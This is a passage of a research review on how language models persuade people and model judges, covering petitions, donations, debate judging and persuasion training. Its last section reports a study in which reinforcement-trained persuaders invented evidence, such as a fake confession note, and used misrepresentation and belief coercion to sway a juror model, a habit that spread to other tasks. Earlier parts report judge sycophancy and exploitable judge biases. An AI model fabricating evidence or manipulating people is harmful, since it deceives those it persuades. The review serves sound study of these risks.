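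The analysis appears to count every argument three times, which makes these results look more certain than they are. Claude wrote 224 arguments (56 claims under four prompts each), but the analysis includes 672, apparently one for each reader's response. Every word count Carrasco-Farré reports is also a multiple of three. Correcting this would make the confidence intervals about 1.7 times as wide (√3). The overall difference in moral language would still be significant, but the separate differences for words about care and harm probably would not.

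Claude and the human writers were about equally persuasive, so there is no sign that the extra moral language helped.

### Trust and similarity on ChangeMyView

Besides presenting an argument, a reply can serve social purposes, such as building trust or stressing what the writer and reader have in common. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used classifiers to detect nine such purposes in replies to 13,504 ChangeMyView posts on social and political subjects. They compared human replies from before 2016 with new ones by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

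Human replies that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other human replies, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 20% of the replies without a delta conveyed knowledge, 84% higher odds would mean that about 32% of the replies with a delta did.

Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective", although trust was one of the rarest purposes in the human replies that won deltas. The models' replies also had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity than those human replies. These are old models, and the newer ones that Poungpeth and colleagues audited relied heavily on logic and evidence, so newer models may no longer fall short on conveying knowledge.

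The "trust" label is also doubtful. The classifier is supposed to detect willingness to rely on someone's judgement, but "I understand your perspective" may just be a polite way to begin disagreeing.

Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply by GPT-3.5 and one by a human that had won a delta for changing the original poster's mind. In 83% of the pairs, most of the workers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The workers could only guess, because the posters never saw GPT-3.5's replies. Their preference stayed about the same whichever mix of knowledge and trust the replies contained, so neither seems to explain it.

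### Adding emotion and persuasive style

Experiments that change an argument's wording give better evidence about the wording's effect. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), language models added emotional framing to arguments. Readers rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals, but their accuracy at spotting fallacies fell by 5.5% in relative terms, and their score for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. Emotional wording may therefore weaken people's scrutiny of an argument even when it does little to convince them.

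Readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment found the arguments more convincing. This is weaker evidence, because an argument that convinces someone may also be more likely to move them.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested a more exaggerated style. Its 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. They saw a prediction by GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive, or in the style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". One propaganda explanation describes a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

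People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style produced a smaller increase that could have been due to chance, and the increase tapered off with propaganda. The explanations were similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain these differences. None of the styles improved people's accuracy, partly because explanations also led them to follow more wrong predictions.

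This experiment provides little evidence about storytelling, despite its title, because "narrative" here means an explanation in prose and none of the published examples recounts a personal experience. The propaganda prompt also included instructions to use bad reasoning as well as strong language, so readers may have resisted either one.

In 71% of the human conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the receiver's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on information. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, the comparison can't show what would have happened if the same person had argued differently, but the result is consistent with the randomised comparison of strategy prompts.

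### Getting people to sign

An appeal can affect people's feelings without changing what they do. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised climate messages that a model had written as letters from the future. The letters increased the parents' empathic engagement, but the study found no consistent evidence that they changed behaviour.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied action on a larger scale, in experiments with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and pig welfare. About a fifth discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with a model. The others talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim.

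The first experiment also measured donations and effort. Persuasive conversations led people to give 8p more of their bonus, on average, to the organisation behind the petition. When people could switch money they had raised to another charity, those who had had persuasive conversations were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with that organisation. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that raised 3p per click, but this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition.

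Facts about the issue had a clear advantage in changing people's opinions, but not in getting them to sign the petition. In the first experiment, prompts that called for facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts. Both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned at random to each:

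| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the other seven strategies, or none | +23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the receiver plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the receiver from shared values to a pledge in small steps | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
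| Identity labelling | Describe the receiver as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the receiver imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give new facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 |

The four strategies with a range must have averaged about 19 points, since the average across all eight was 19.7. Emotional appeals therefore did get people to sign, but so did the other strategies. With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of less than roughly four points between two strategies could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show, for example, that making a plan works better than arousing outrage. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and issue information is much harder to attribute to chance.

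The choice of strategy made a much larger difference to opinions. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies produced no significant change. Across the eight strategies, the average amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with the effect on support and at −0.16 with the effect on signing.

The eight strategies may have had such similar effects on signing partly because they had a lot in common. In every persuasive conversation, the model brought up the petition and tried to get a signature, while the control group talked about something else. Much of the effect could come from hearing about the petition and being asked to sign it. A second control group, in which the model described the petition neutrally and mentioned that people could sign it, would show how much the persuasion added.

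The strategies may also have worked on different people. Signing rose mainly among existing supporters, while opinions moved most among everyone else. Someone who already objects to how farmers keep pigs doesn't need more facts about pigs. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' opinions had no room to rise, and found that it did not.

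Planning may be more useful outside this experiment. It usually helps with things people intend to do but put off, such as going to vote, whereas these participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended. The ranking could therefore change for actions that take more time or effort.

### Raising money for charity

In the last experiment of the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Receivers had a text conversation with a canvasser or Claude, or a neutral conversation with a model, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude was prompted to explain, with concrete facts, what individual donations achieve.

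Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13p more. The 13p difference is less reliable because the conversations also affected who donated.

A prompt built on facts can evidently raise donations, so the weak petition result for issue information isn't a reason to avoid facts when asking people to act. It may matter whether the facts describe the problem or what the reader can do about it. This experiment can't test that because Claude had only one strategy prompt, while the canvassers chose their own approach. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, whereas Claude could write long messages almost instantly. Giving a second Claude group the issue-information prompt would have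 separated the effect of the content from the effects of speed and message length.

The effect also didn't last, or at least didn't carry over to a new decision. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect of either Claude or the canvassers on how much those people gave.

### Why receivers' ratings don't identify the cause

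After the conversation, receivers rated their partner on 14 statements, two for each of seven possible mechanisms. The mechanisms were the individual strategies from the petition experiment, such as arousing emotion or helping the receiver make a plan. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The differences were largest for planning (15.0 points) and commitment (12.6), followed by impact information (10.3), the only mechanism Claude's prompt targeted.

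The seven higher ratings do not establish that Claude succeeded by helping people plan. Someone who found the conversation convincing may agree with almost any favourable statement about it, so the ratings could all reflect one good overall impression. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Deciding to donate could also affect the ratings, if people who have decided to give then describe themselves as committed.

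Mediation analysis wouldn't solve the problem, because a rating that only measured how much people liked the conversation could still appear to explain part of Claude's lead. It would also be hard to tell how much of the lead each of the seven ratings explains, because they rise together.

The petition experiment gives better evidence because it assigned strategies at random. Receivers generally gave their highest rating to the mechanism that the model's prompt targeted, so the prompts changed how people experienced the conversation. Yet signing rates differed much less across strategies than opinions did, and the strategies that taught people the most were no better at getting signatures. A strategy can therefore produce the intended feeling even if that feeling isn't what makes people act.

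The best content depends on the outcome a persuader wants. Facts about the issue work best for changing opinions, while a flexible mix did better at getting signatures, though most of the alternatives were too close to rank. An automated search would probably keep the issue-information prompt if it scored prompts by changes in agreement, but discard it if it scored them by signatures.

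## What persuades model judges

A debate strategy succeeds when the judge picks its side, so automated search favours whatever that judge responds to. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* by having models decide real legal disputes. They chose 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each case had at least one dissenting judge, which suggests a competent lawyer could have decided it either way.

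GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. Twenty model judges then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win. Some of the 20 judges were the same model run with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge decided 1,200 trials, and all of them read the same pairs of arguments.

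### Measuring persuadability

These cases have no agreed right answer, so Suttle and Lillis measured how much the verdict depended on which model had written the arguments. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials the two advocates won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. The maximum value of p is 0.5, which occurs when the same advocate always wins. A judge's overall score is the average of p over the six possible pairs of advocates.

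Overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

Chance alone produces a score above zero, because the formula doesn't account for which advocate did better. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest scores are therefore closer to the score of an unpersuadable judge than they look, although the advocates' results differed significantly with every judge.

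A low score can also occur either because the judge assessed the case independently or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

### One advocate or two

To separate these causes, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. They tested this with and without the judge's earlier answer visible to it. They also reversed the order of the arguments in the two-sided trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

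| Judge | Persuadability, two advocates | Changed verdict, one advocate | Changed verdict, one advocate and own answer shown | Verdict reversed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 0.10 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 0.11 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning on) | 0.20 | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 92% | 38% |
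| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 0.09 | 82% | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability with two advocates, but a single advocate changed its verdict 82% of the time. Reversing the order of two arguments changed its verdict about half the time, as random guessing would. Its low score therefore probably reflects an inability to compare arguments. The 82% also includes some changes that the advocate didn't cause. Without any arguments, GPT-5 nano gave its usual answer only 72% of the time, so two runs of the same question could differ up to 40% of the time.

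Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 seem to score low because they reach verdicts independently of the arguments. A single argument rarely changed their verdicts when they started afresh, and Claude Sonnet clearly favoured one side in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it.

But Claude Sonnet changed its verdict five times as often when it could see its own earlier answer. The other Claude configurations showed the same pattern. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When the earlier answer is visible, the argument appears as a user's reply to it, whereas a judge reading two advocates has no single user to agree with. Success in one-to-one persuasion is therefore a poor predictor of which arguments will win a debate.

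A single adviser can make a model judge more or less accurate, depending on which answer the adviser defends. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue whether claims about Covid were true, with web sources to cite for either answer. The judge heard either two opposing debaters or one adviser, who defended the right answer half the time.

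As a judge, the small model Qwen2.5 7B was right about 71% of the time after a debate and 52% after hearing one adviser. Always believing the adviser would have made it right 50% of the time, so it came close to doing that. GPT-4o also became more accurate with a truthful adviser and much less accurate with a misleading one. The adviser's capability affected GPT-4o but not Qwen2.5 7B. The same broad pattern appeared with 184 claims about climate change.

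People were also easily swayed. When the adviser wrongly contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49% kept it. When the adviser correctly contradicted people who had started with a wrong answer, 75% switched.

### Content and form

GPT-5.1 might win because it finds better legal points, or because it presents the same points better. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations by giving the advocates two prompts. One contained only the facts and the legal question. The other also included a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should help an advocate that would otherwise miss a good point.

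They then had GPT-4o argue against itself, with the summary on one side only, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Four judges decided each contest. The version with the real arguments won more often in all eight matchups:

| Judge | GPT-4o with real arguments | GPT-5.1 with real arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
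| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

Suttle and Lillis report a p-value of 0.0039 for eight wins in eight matchups, which is the chance of eight heads in eight coin tosses (1 in 256). That calculation treats the matchups as independent. If the four judges read the same pairs of arguments, as they did in the main experiment, one set of arguments that happened to be strong could have produced several of the wins. The result for GPT-4o with DeepSeek-chat is stronger evidence, because its p-value of 0.0005 remains significant after allowing for eight tests.

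The summary was the only difference between the two versions, so it must have caused any real improvement. It probably helped by supplying legal content, although an advocate could also have borrowed its wording or structure. The effect may be small because a strong advocate can think of most of the real arguments without help, and GPT-5.1 did gain less from the summary than GPT-4o did. The small effect therefore doesn't show that form explains the rest of GPT-5.1's success.

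Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases. Models generally know more American law than Irish law, so if judges respond to legal content, the choice of advocate should matter more in the American cases. Persuadability was lower for Ireland in 34 of 40 comparisons (20 judges, each with two kinds of prompt), and the difference between the countries was significant in 13 of the 40.

This is weaker evidence than the matchups. Each jurisdiction has only five cases, and the American ones may have been more evenly balanced. All 40 comparisons also use the same 15 cases, so they aren't 40 separate confirmations. The expected direction isn't obvious, since Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge with secure knowledge of the law might be harder to persuade. With only about 33 trials per pair of advocates in each jurisdiction, chance would also produce a score of about 0.07, and several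 of the Irish scores are no higher than that.

The evidence suggests that content plays some part, but it isn't enough to estimate how large a part. A more direct test would have one model rewrite every argument in the same style without adding or removing any points. If GPT-5.1's arguments still beat GPT-4o's, style couldn't be the main reason.

Form can strongly affect model judges in other tasks. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the writing style of research proposals and found that four general-purpose model judges were sensitive to style and poor at detecting differences in substance. Style changed their ratings of clarity most, which is reasonable, but it also changed their ratings of feasibility.

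### How many arguments, and which kind

The number of factual claims is the best-supported predictor of whether a text persuades people. Suttle and Lillis instead counted the separate points that directly support an advocate's side, and one such point might contain five factual claims or none.

Whether more arguments helped depended on the judge. With five of the 20 judges (GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning and all four Qwen3 configurations), the side with more arguments won significantly more than half the time, at 54% to 59%. With three others (Gemini 3 Pro at both reasoning settings and GPT-5.1 at its low setting), it won significantly less than half the time, at 43% to 46%. With the remaining 12, its win rate did not differ significantly from half.

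A logistic regression found a significant relationship between the number of arguments and the odds of winning for 12 judges. More arguments went with higher odds for ten of them and lower odds for two. For the Qwen3 judges, each extra argument was associated with nearly 40% higher odds, which would raise a 50% win rate to about 58%.

Part of this pattern may come from the advocates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments on average (4.3) and Gemini 3 Pro the fewest (3.5). A judge that favoured Claude's writing for another reason would therefore appear to favour more arguments. As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to favour fewer arguments, but it may have favoured its own writing. Comparing arguments by a single advocate would remove this problem, but the published regressions use the argument count alone.

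The counts are also uncertain. Two research assistants counted the arguments in the same 50 texts and agreed on the count for only one, mainly because one of them split the texts more finely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled all 1,200 texts, and its counts correlated at 0.55 with the reconciled human counts. Under the 300-word limit, an advocate who makes six points has about 50 words for each, so the judges that favoured fewer arguments may have been rewarding fuller explanations.

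Suttle and Lillis also sorted arguments into four types: the text of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, and precedent. Across all the judges, submissions that relied mainly on the text did best, while those that relied mainly on purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates.

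This doesn't show that appealing to purpose is a bad strategy. Lawyers usually cite the wording of the law when it supports them, and may turn to purpose only when it doesn't. The 15 cases contain just 30 positions to defend, so a few weak ones could produce the whole pattern. The labels are also unreliable. Claude matched the reconciled human label for the main argument only half the time, though this is better than guessing among four types.

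Advocates who opened with a precedent were more successful overall, probably because a party with a helpful precedent has a stronger case. However, they were less successful before the two Gemini 3 Pro judges and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Mixing different types of argument made little difference. Advocates who did so won slightly more often than expected with 15 of the 20 judges, but the largest relative gain was about 4%, and only three results were significant.

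### Psychological techniques

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested techniques by prompting models to use them, which gives better evidence of cause than sorting finished arguments. A persuader model used one of 11 techniques to write a paragraph promoting a false statement, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). A receiver model then read the paragraph and completed the statement, and persuasion succeeded if it gave the false answer. The study used 1,919 false statements, and each model played both roles.

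The table gives success rates for seven of the techniques. The GPT-4o figures are averages calculated from its results in four subject areas.

| Technique | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Fluency (clear, rhythmic, memorable wording) | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Scarcity (rare or exclusive information) | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
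| Authority | 33% | 42% | 61% | 20% |
| Many shallow arguments | 24% | 48% | 70% | 17% |
| Well-reasoned arguments | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 7% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that no technique works best everywhere. Scarcity was the most successful with Llama, repetition with Qwen, and fluency with Falcon and GPT-4o. The best technique also varied by subject for the three smaller models, though the difference was sometimes only a point or two. Still, fluency ranked first or second with all four models.

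These results have two weaknesses as evidence about what persuades models. The same model wrote and read each paragraph, so a technique may fail because the model writes it badly or because the model resists it. The receiver may also have copied the false answer without accepting any argument. Repetition puts the answer into the text several times, and the fluency prompt allows repetition too. In a related test, all the models succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the statement that the receiver had to complete, as one would expect if copying played a part. A control paragraph that mentioned Paris equally often without arguing for it would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

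### Length and position

Judges also respond to properties unrelated to an argument's merits, most obviously the order in which they read the arguments. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Three judges significantly favoured the first argument and five the second. Order can also affect human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

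The position a model judge prefers can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues had four model judges compare summaries of nearly equal length, and reversing the order of the summaries changed 24% to 53% of the choices. Judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the original article, whether that summary came first or second. Letting them answer "equal" and prompting them to reflect before choosing reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%.

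Having each side argue in both positions, as DebateQD does, keeps the contest fair but makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge decides half of its debates by position alone, and the better argument wins 80% of the rest. Averaged over both orders, the better argument wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80%, or 65%. A feature with a moderate effect could then be hard to distinguish from noise.

Swapping the order of two arguments doesn't remove a judge's preference for the longer one. People often prefer longer answers too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, measured a length preference of 12.9% among people and 17.3% among model judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) collects human choices between long answers to questions. When GPT-4o disagreed with those choices, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter in 171.

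The effect of extra length depends heavily on what the added text contains. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) added an authoritative-sounding clause with no content to some answers, and GPT-4o mini preferred the longer version every time. However, the model penalised obvious padding. In *Reliability without Validity*, the same model had the largest length bias of 21 judges, but its score was only 0.010. A judge can therefore show almost no length bias on a test and still reliably prefer answers with empty elaboration.

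All judges in *Judging the Judges*, even those that disliked padding, usually preferred a complete answer to one with its ending cut off. Preferring the longer text can therefore be good judgement. In the legal experiment, it is unclear whether GPT-4o lost because its arguments were weaker or because it wrote less. The advocates had the same word limit but could write less than it allowed, and the published comparisons don't adjust for length.

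### Model judges and people

Suttle and Lillis also had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and choose the argument in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.116, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges rated GPT-4o poorly, but neither graduate did. One graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last, and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5.

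This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model judges respond to something the graduates didn't value. Each advocate appeared in only 90 of a graduate's comparisons, so a win rate of 49% for GPT-4o could plausibly reflect a true rate from 39% to 59%. The tasks also differed, because the graduates predicted what would persuade someone else and compared arguments for the same side, whereas the models decided cases between opposing sides.

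The graduates' disagreement also limits what any model could achieve. If two people with similar training agree on 56% of pairs, a model that agrees with one of them 56% of the time matches that person as well as the other one does. Researchers who want to replace human judges with a model therefore need to know how often people agree with each other on the same task.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* provides better evidence that people and models find different features persuasive, because it uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply changed their view. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both audiences, but replies that used words absent from the original post did better with people and worse with models.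 Definitive words such as "certainly" were associated with slightly more success among people and made no clear difference to models. Models also gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to appeals to credibility.

These are correlations, so novelty may reflect something else, such as new evidence. They still show why agreement on average isn't enough. A model judge could correctly prefer most delta-winning replies, as the judge in *Ψ-Bench* tended to, and still mislead a researcher about whether novelty helps an argument.

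Even agreement on verdicts can exaggerate how similar model and human judges are. In the Covid experiment by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o and human judges gave the same verdict on 68% of claims after a debate. Both were right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 58% even if their mistakes were unrelated. When they heard a single adviser instead, they agreed on only 52%. Giving GPT-4o the beliefs and background of each human judge raised agreement to 65% with a single adviser but made no real difference after a debate.

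A model judge can therefore be useful for a first comparison of many arguments, as long as researchers check a sample with people. It is a poor substitute for human judges for finding out which features persuade people, because the same feature can have opposite effects on models and people.

### Could a search learn its judge's tastes?

Judges have individual preferences that are stable enough for a search to exploit. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 model judges choose between pairs of responses and separately compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They then modelled each judge's choices with a logistic regression:

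P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d measures how the two responses compare on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight for this judge, and b accounts for any general leaning towards A or B. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

After Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons, though only 64% for factual accuracy. The weights judges gave the attributes differed much more. Their correlation averaged 0.61 between judges, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 between estimates from different halves of one judge's data. Two judges can therefore agree that one response is more detailed and the other more insightful, but consistently disagree about which is better.

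DebateQD's search could have fitted its strategies to its only judge, Qwen2.5. All four Qwen3 configurations in the legal experiment favoured the side with more arguments. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, many shallow arguments also persuaded Qwen2.5 7B more often than well-reasoned ones did (48% against 41%), while the reverse was true for Llama. DebateQD's strategies may therefore have succeeded partly by making more points than their opponents.

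This is only a hypothesis. The four Qwen3 configurations are two models, each run with reasoning on and off, and Qwen3 may not share Qwen2.5's preferences. Cao and colleagues found that two generations of Google's Gemma models had different preferences. Falcon also preferred many shallow arguments, so that preference isn't unique to Qwen. DebateQD's 150-word limit leaves little room for extra points.

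Researchers could test whether DebateQD's search selected for debates with more arguments by counting the separate arguments in debates from early and late generations. If it did, the number should rise even among debates of equal length. If researchers repeated the search with a judge such as Gemini 3 Pro, which favoured fewer arguments, the number should rise less or fall.

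## What training for persuasion amplifies

Persuasion training changes the model itself, so habits that succeed in training can show up later under an ordinary prompt. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small models to change a receiver's belief and tracked how the models' arguments changed. They gave the persuader a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication much easier to identify than in an open debate because any specific fact that isn't on the list is invented.

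### Prosecuting old trials

The evidence comes from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and another 100 for testing. The persuader plays the prosecutor and reads a numbered list of evidence. The receiver plays a juror who knows the charge but hasn't seen the list. The persuader is instructed to make conviction as likely as possible while being honest about what it presents.

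Each game has three turns. The persuader writes an argument of about 500 words, and the receiver replies with its reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral receiver starts at 0.5. A stubborn one starts at 0.1, and its prompt tells it to demand overwhelming evidence. The persuader's reward is:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument was true.

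The persuaders were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the receiver was a larger Qwen model. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model attempts the same task several times and the attempts that score above their average become more likely.

### Forty-two strategies

The receiver model also labelled the finished arguments, using a list of 42 persuasive strategies. Wei and colleagues call 31 of them aligned, including logical appeals, expert endorsement and storytelling, and the other 11 misaligned:

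| Misaligned strategy | Type | What the persuader does |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Distortive | Presents facts that are not in the evidence |
| Misrepresentation | Distortive | Distorts a real item of evidence |
| Rumours | Distortive | Presents gossip or hearsay as part of the record |
| False promises | Distortive | Offers rewards that will never come |
| Belief coercion | Coercive | Dictates a probability or verdict to the receiver |
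| Procedural manipulation | Coercive | Misstates the rules, such as who has the burden of proof |
| Authority impersonation | Coercive | Gives orders in the voice of an official body |
| Threats | Coercive | Threatens bad consequences |
| Social punishment | Coercive | Uses group pressure to force agreement |
| Creating dependency | Coercive | Makes the receiver reliant on the persuader |
| Discouragement | Coercive | Undermines the receiver's confidence |

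The boundary between the two groups is debatable. Time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear count as aligned, while telling a juror which verdict to reach counts as coercion, even though real prosecutors routinely do that. The count of invented facts is easier to interpret because it includes only specific, checkable additions, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date, and excludes unjustified conclusions and doubtful cases.

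Doctoral students checked the model's labels for the 11 misaligned strategies in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.81). Seeing the model's labels first may have raised their agreement.

### More persuasion and more fabrication

Over 100 training steps against the stubborn receiver, Qwen3-4B's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.37 to 0.86. This receiver starts 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 0.86 means it finished 96% sure on average. At that average, the receiver can have finished below 50% in no more than about 8% of games, so the verdict could hardly depend on how strong the real evidence was.

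During training, the number of invented facts rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the stubborn receiver contained at least one, compared with 73% of games when Qwen3-4B trained against the neutral receiver. Misrepresentation and belief coercion also increased sharply.

One of the published games concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the receiver put the probability of guilt at 0.45, citing the lack of a confession or an eyewitness to the theft. In the next turn, the trained Qwen3-4B invented a note in one defendant's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell") and surveillance video from a public house, timed at 8:17 p.m. Surveillance video didn't exist at the time of any of these trials. In a forgery case, Qwen3-8B gave its invented evidence numbers, as if the items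 were on the evidence list.

These fabrications are specific and look like evidence. The confession supplied what the receiver had said was missing. A tool that counted checkable claims without comparing them with the record would score these arguments as more informative. The same problem could affect any study that uses claim density to measure how much information a persuader provides.

After the Old Bailey training, both models also invented substantially more facts in two tasks they hadn't been trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using facts such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.

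### Which strategies accompany success

To see which strategies the reward favours, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games by the two models against the stubborn receiver. Some prompts left the choice of strategy open, some demanded a single strategy, and some listed all 42 with the misaligned ones forbidden. The researchers then correlated the use of each strategy with the receiver's final belief, after removing differences between cases and between prompts and models:

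rₖ = Corr(xₖ − aₖ − bₖ, y − a − b)

Here y is the final belief, and xₖ is 1 if the persuader used strategy k in that game and 0 if it didn't. The term a adjusts y for the prompt and model, and b adjusts it for the case; aₖ and bₖ do the same for xₖ. If we expect a game to end at 0.85, given its case, prompt and model, and it ends at 0.92, its adjusted belief is +0.07. If we expect the persuader to use false information in 60% of such games, a game where it does scores +0.4 and one where it doesn't scores −0.6. A positive correlation means that games with more of the strategy than expected tended to end with more belief than expected.

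Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations with belief, but logical appeal and anchoring (giving the receiver an early reference point) also correlated positively. The reward therefore favours whatever changes the receiver's mind, whether or not it is honest. Wei and colleagues suggest that, among successful strategies, training favours those that are easiest to discover.

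These are still correlations, and belief coercion could be a result of successful persuasion, like the maximizers in the quiz. In the forgery case, the receiver already put the probability of guilt at 0.92 when the persuader announced that it was "98% or higher". Strategies also occur together, since a persuader that invents a confession will probably draw logical conclusions from it and demand a conviction. The analysis considers each strategy separately, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

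The adjustment may also discard the best evidence about cause. The researchers chose the strategy for each single-strategy prompt, so comparing average results across those prompts would show which instructions worked. Subtracting each prompt's average removes that comparison and leaves mostly differences in how the model followed the same prompt. A more direct test would replace an argument's invented facts with the same number of words about real evidence and show both versions to identical receivers. The last turn would be the easiest to edit because no later reply depends on it.

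Training can also amplify features that don't make the text more persuasive. GRPO gives the same credit to every part of a successful attempt, so a phrase that often appears beside an effective fabrication can become more common. That a feature becomes more common during training is therefore weak evidence that the feature itself persuades.

### Lies and mistakes

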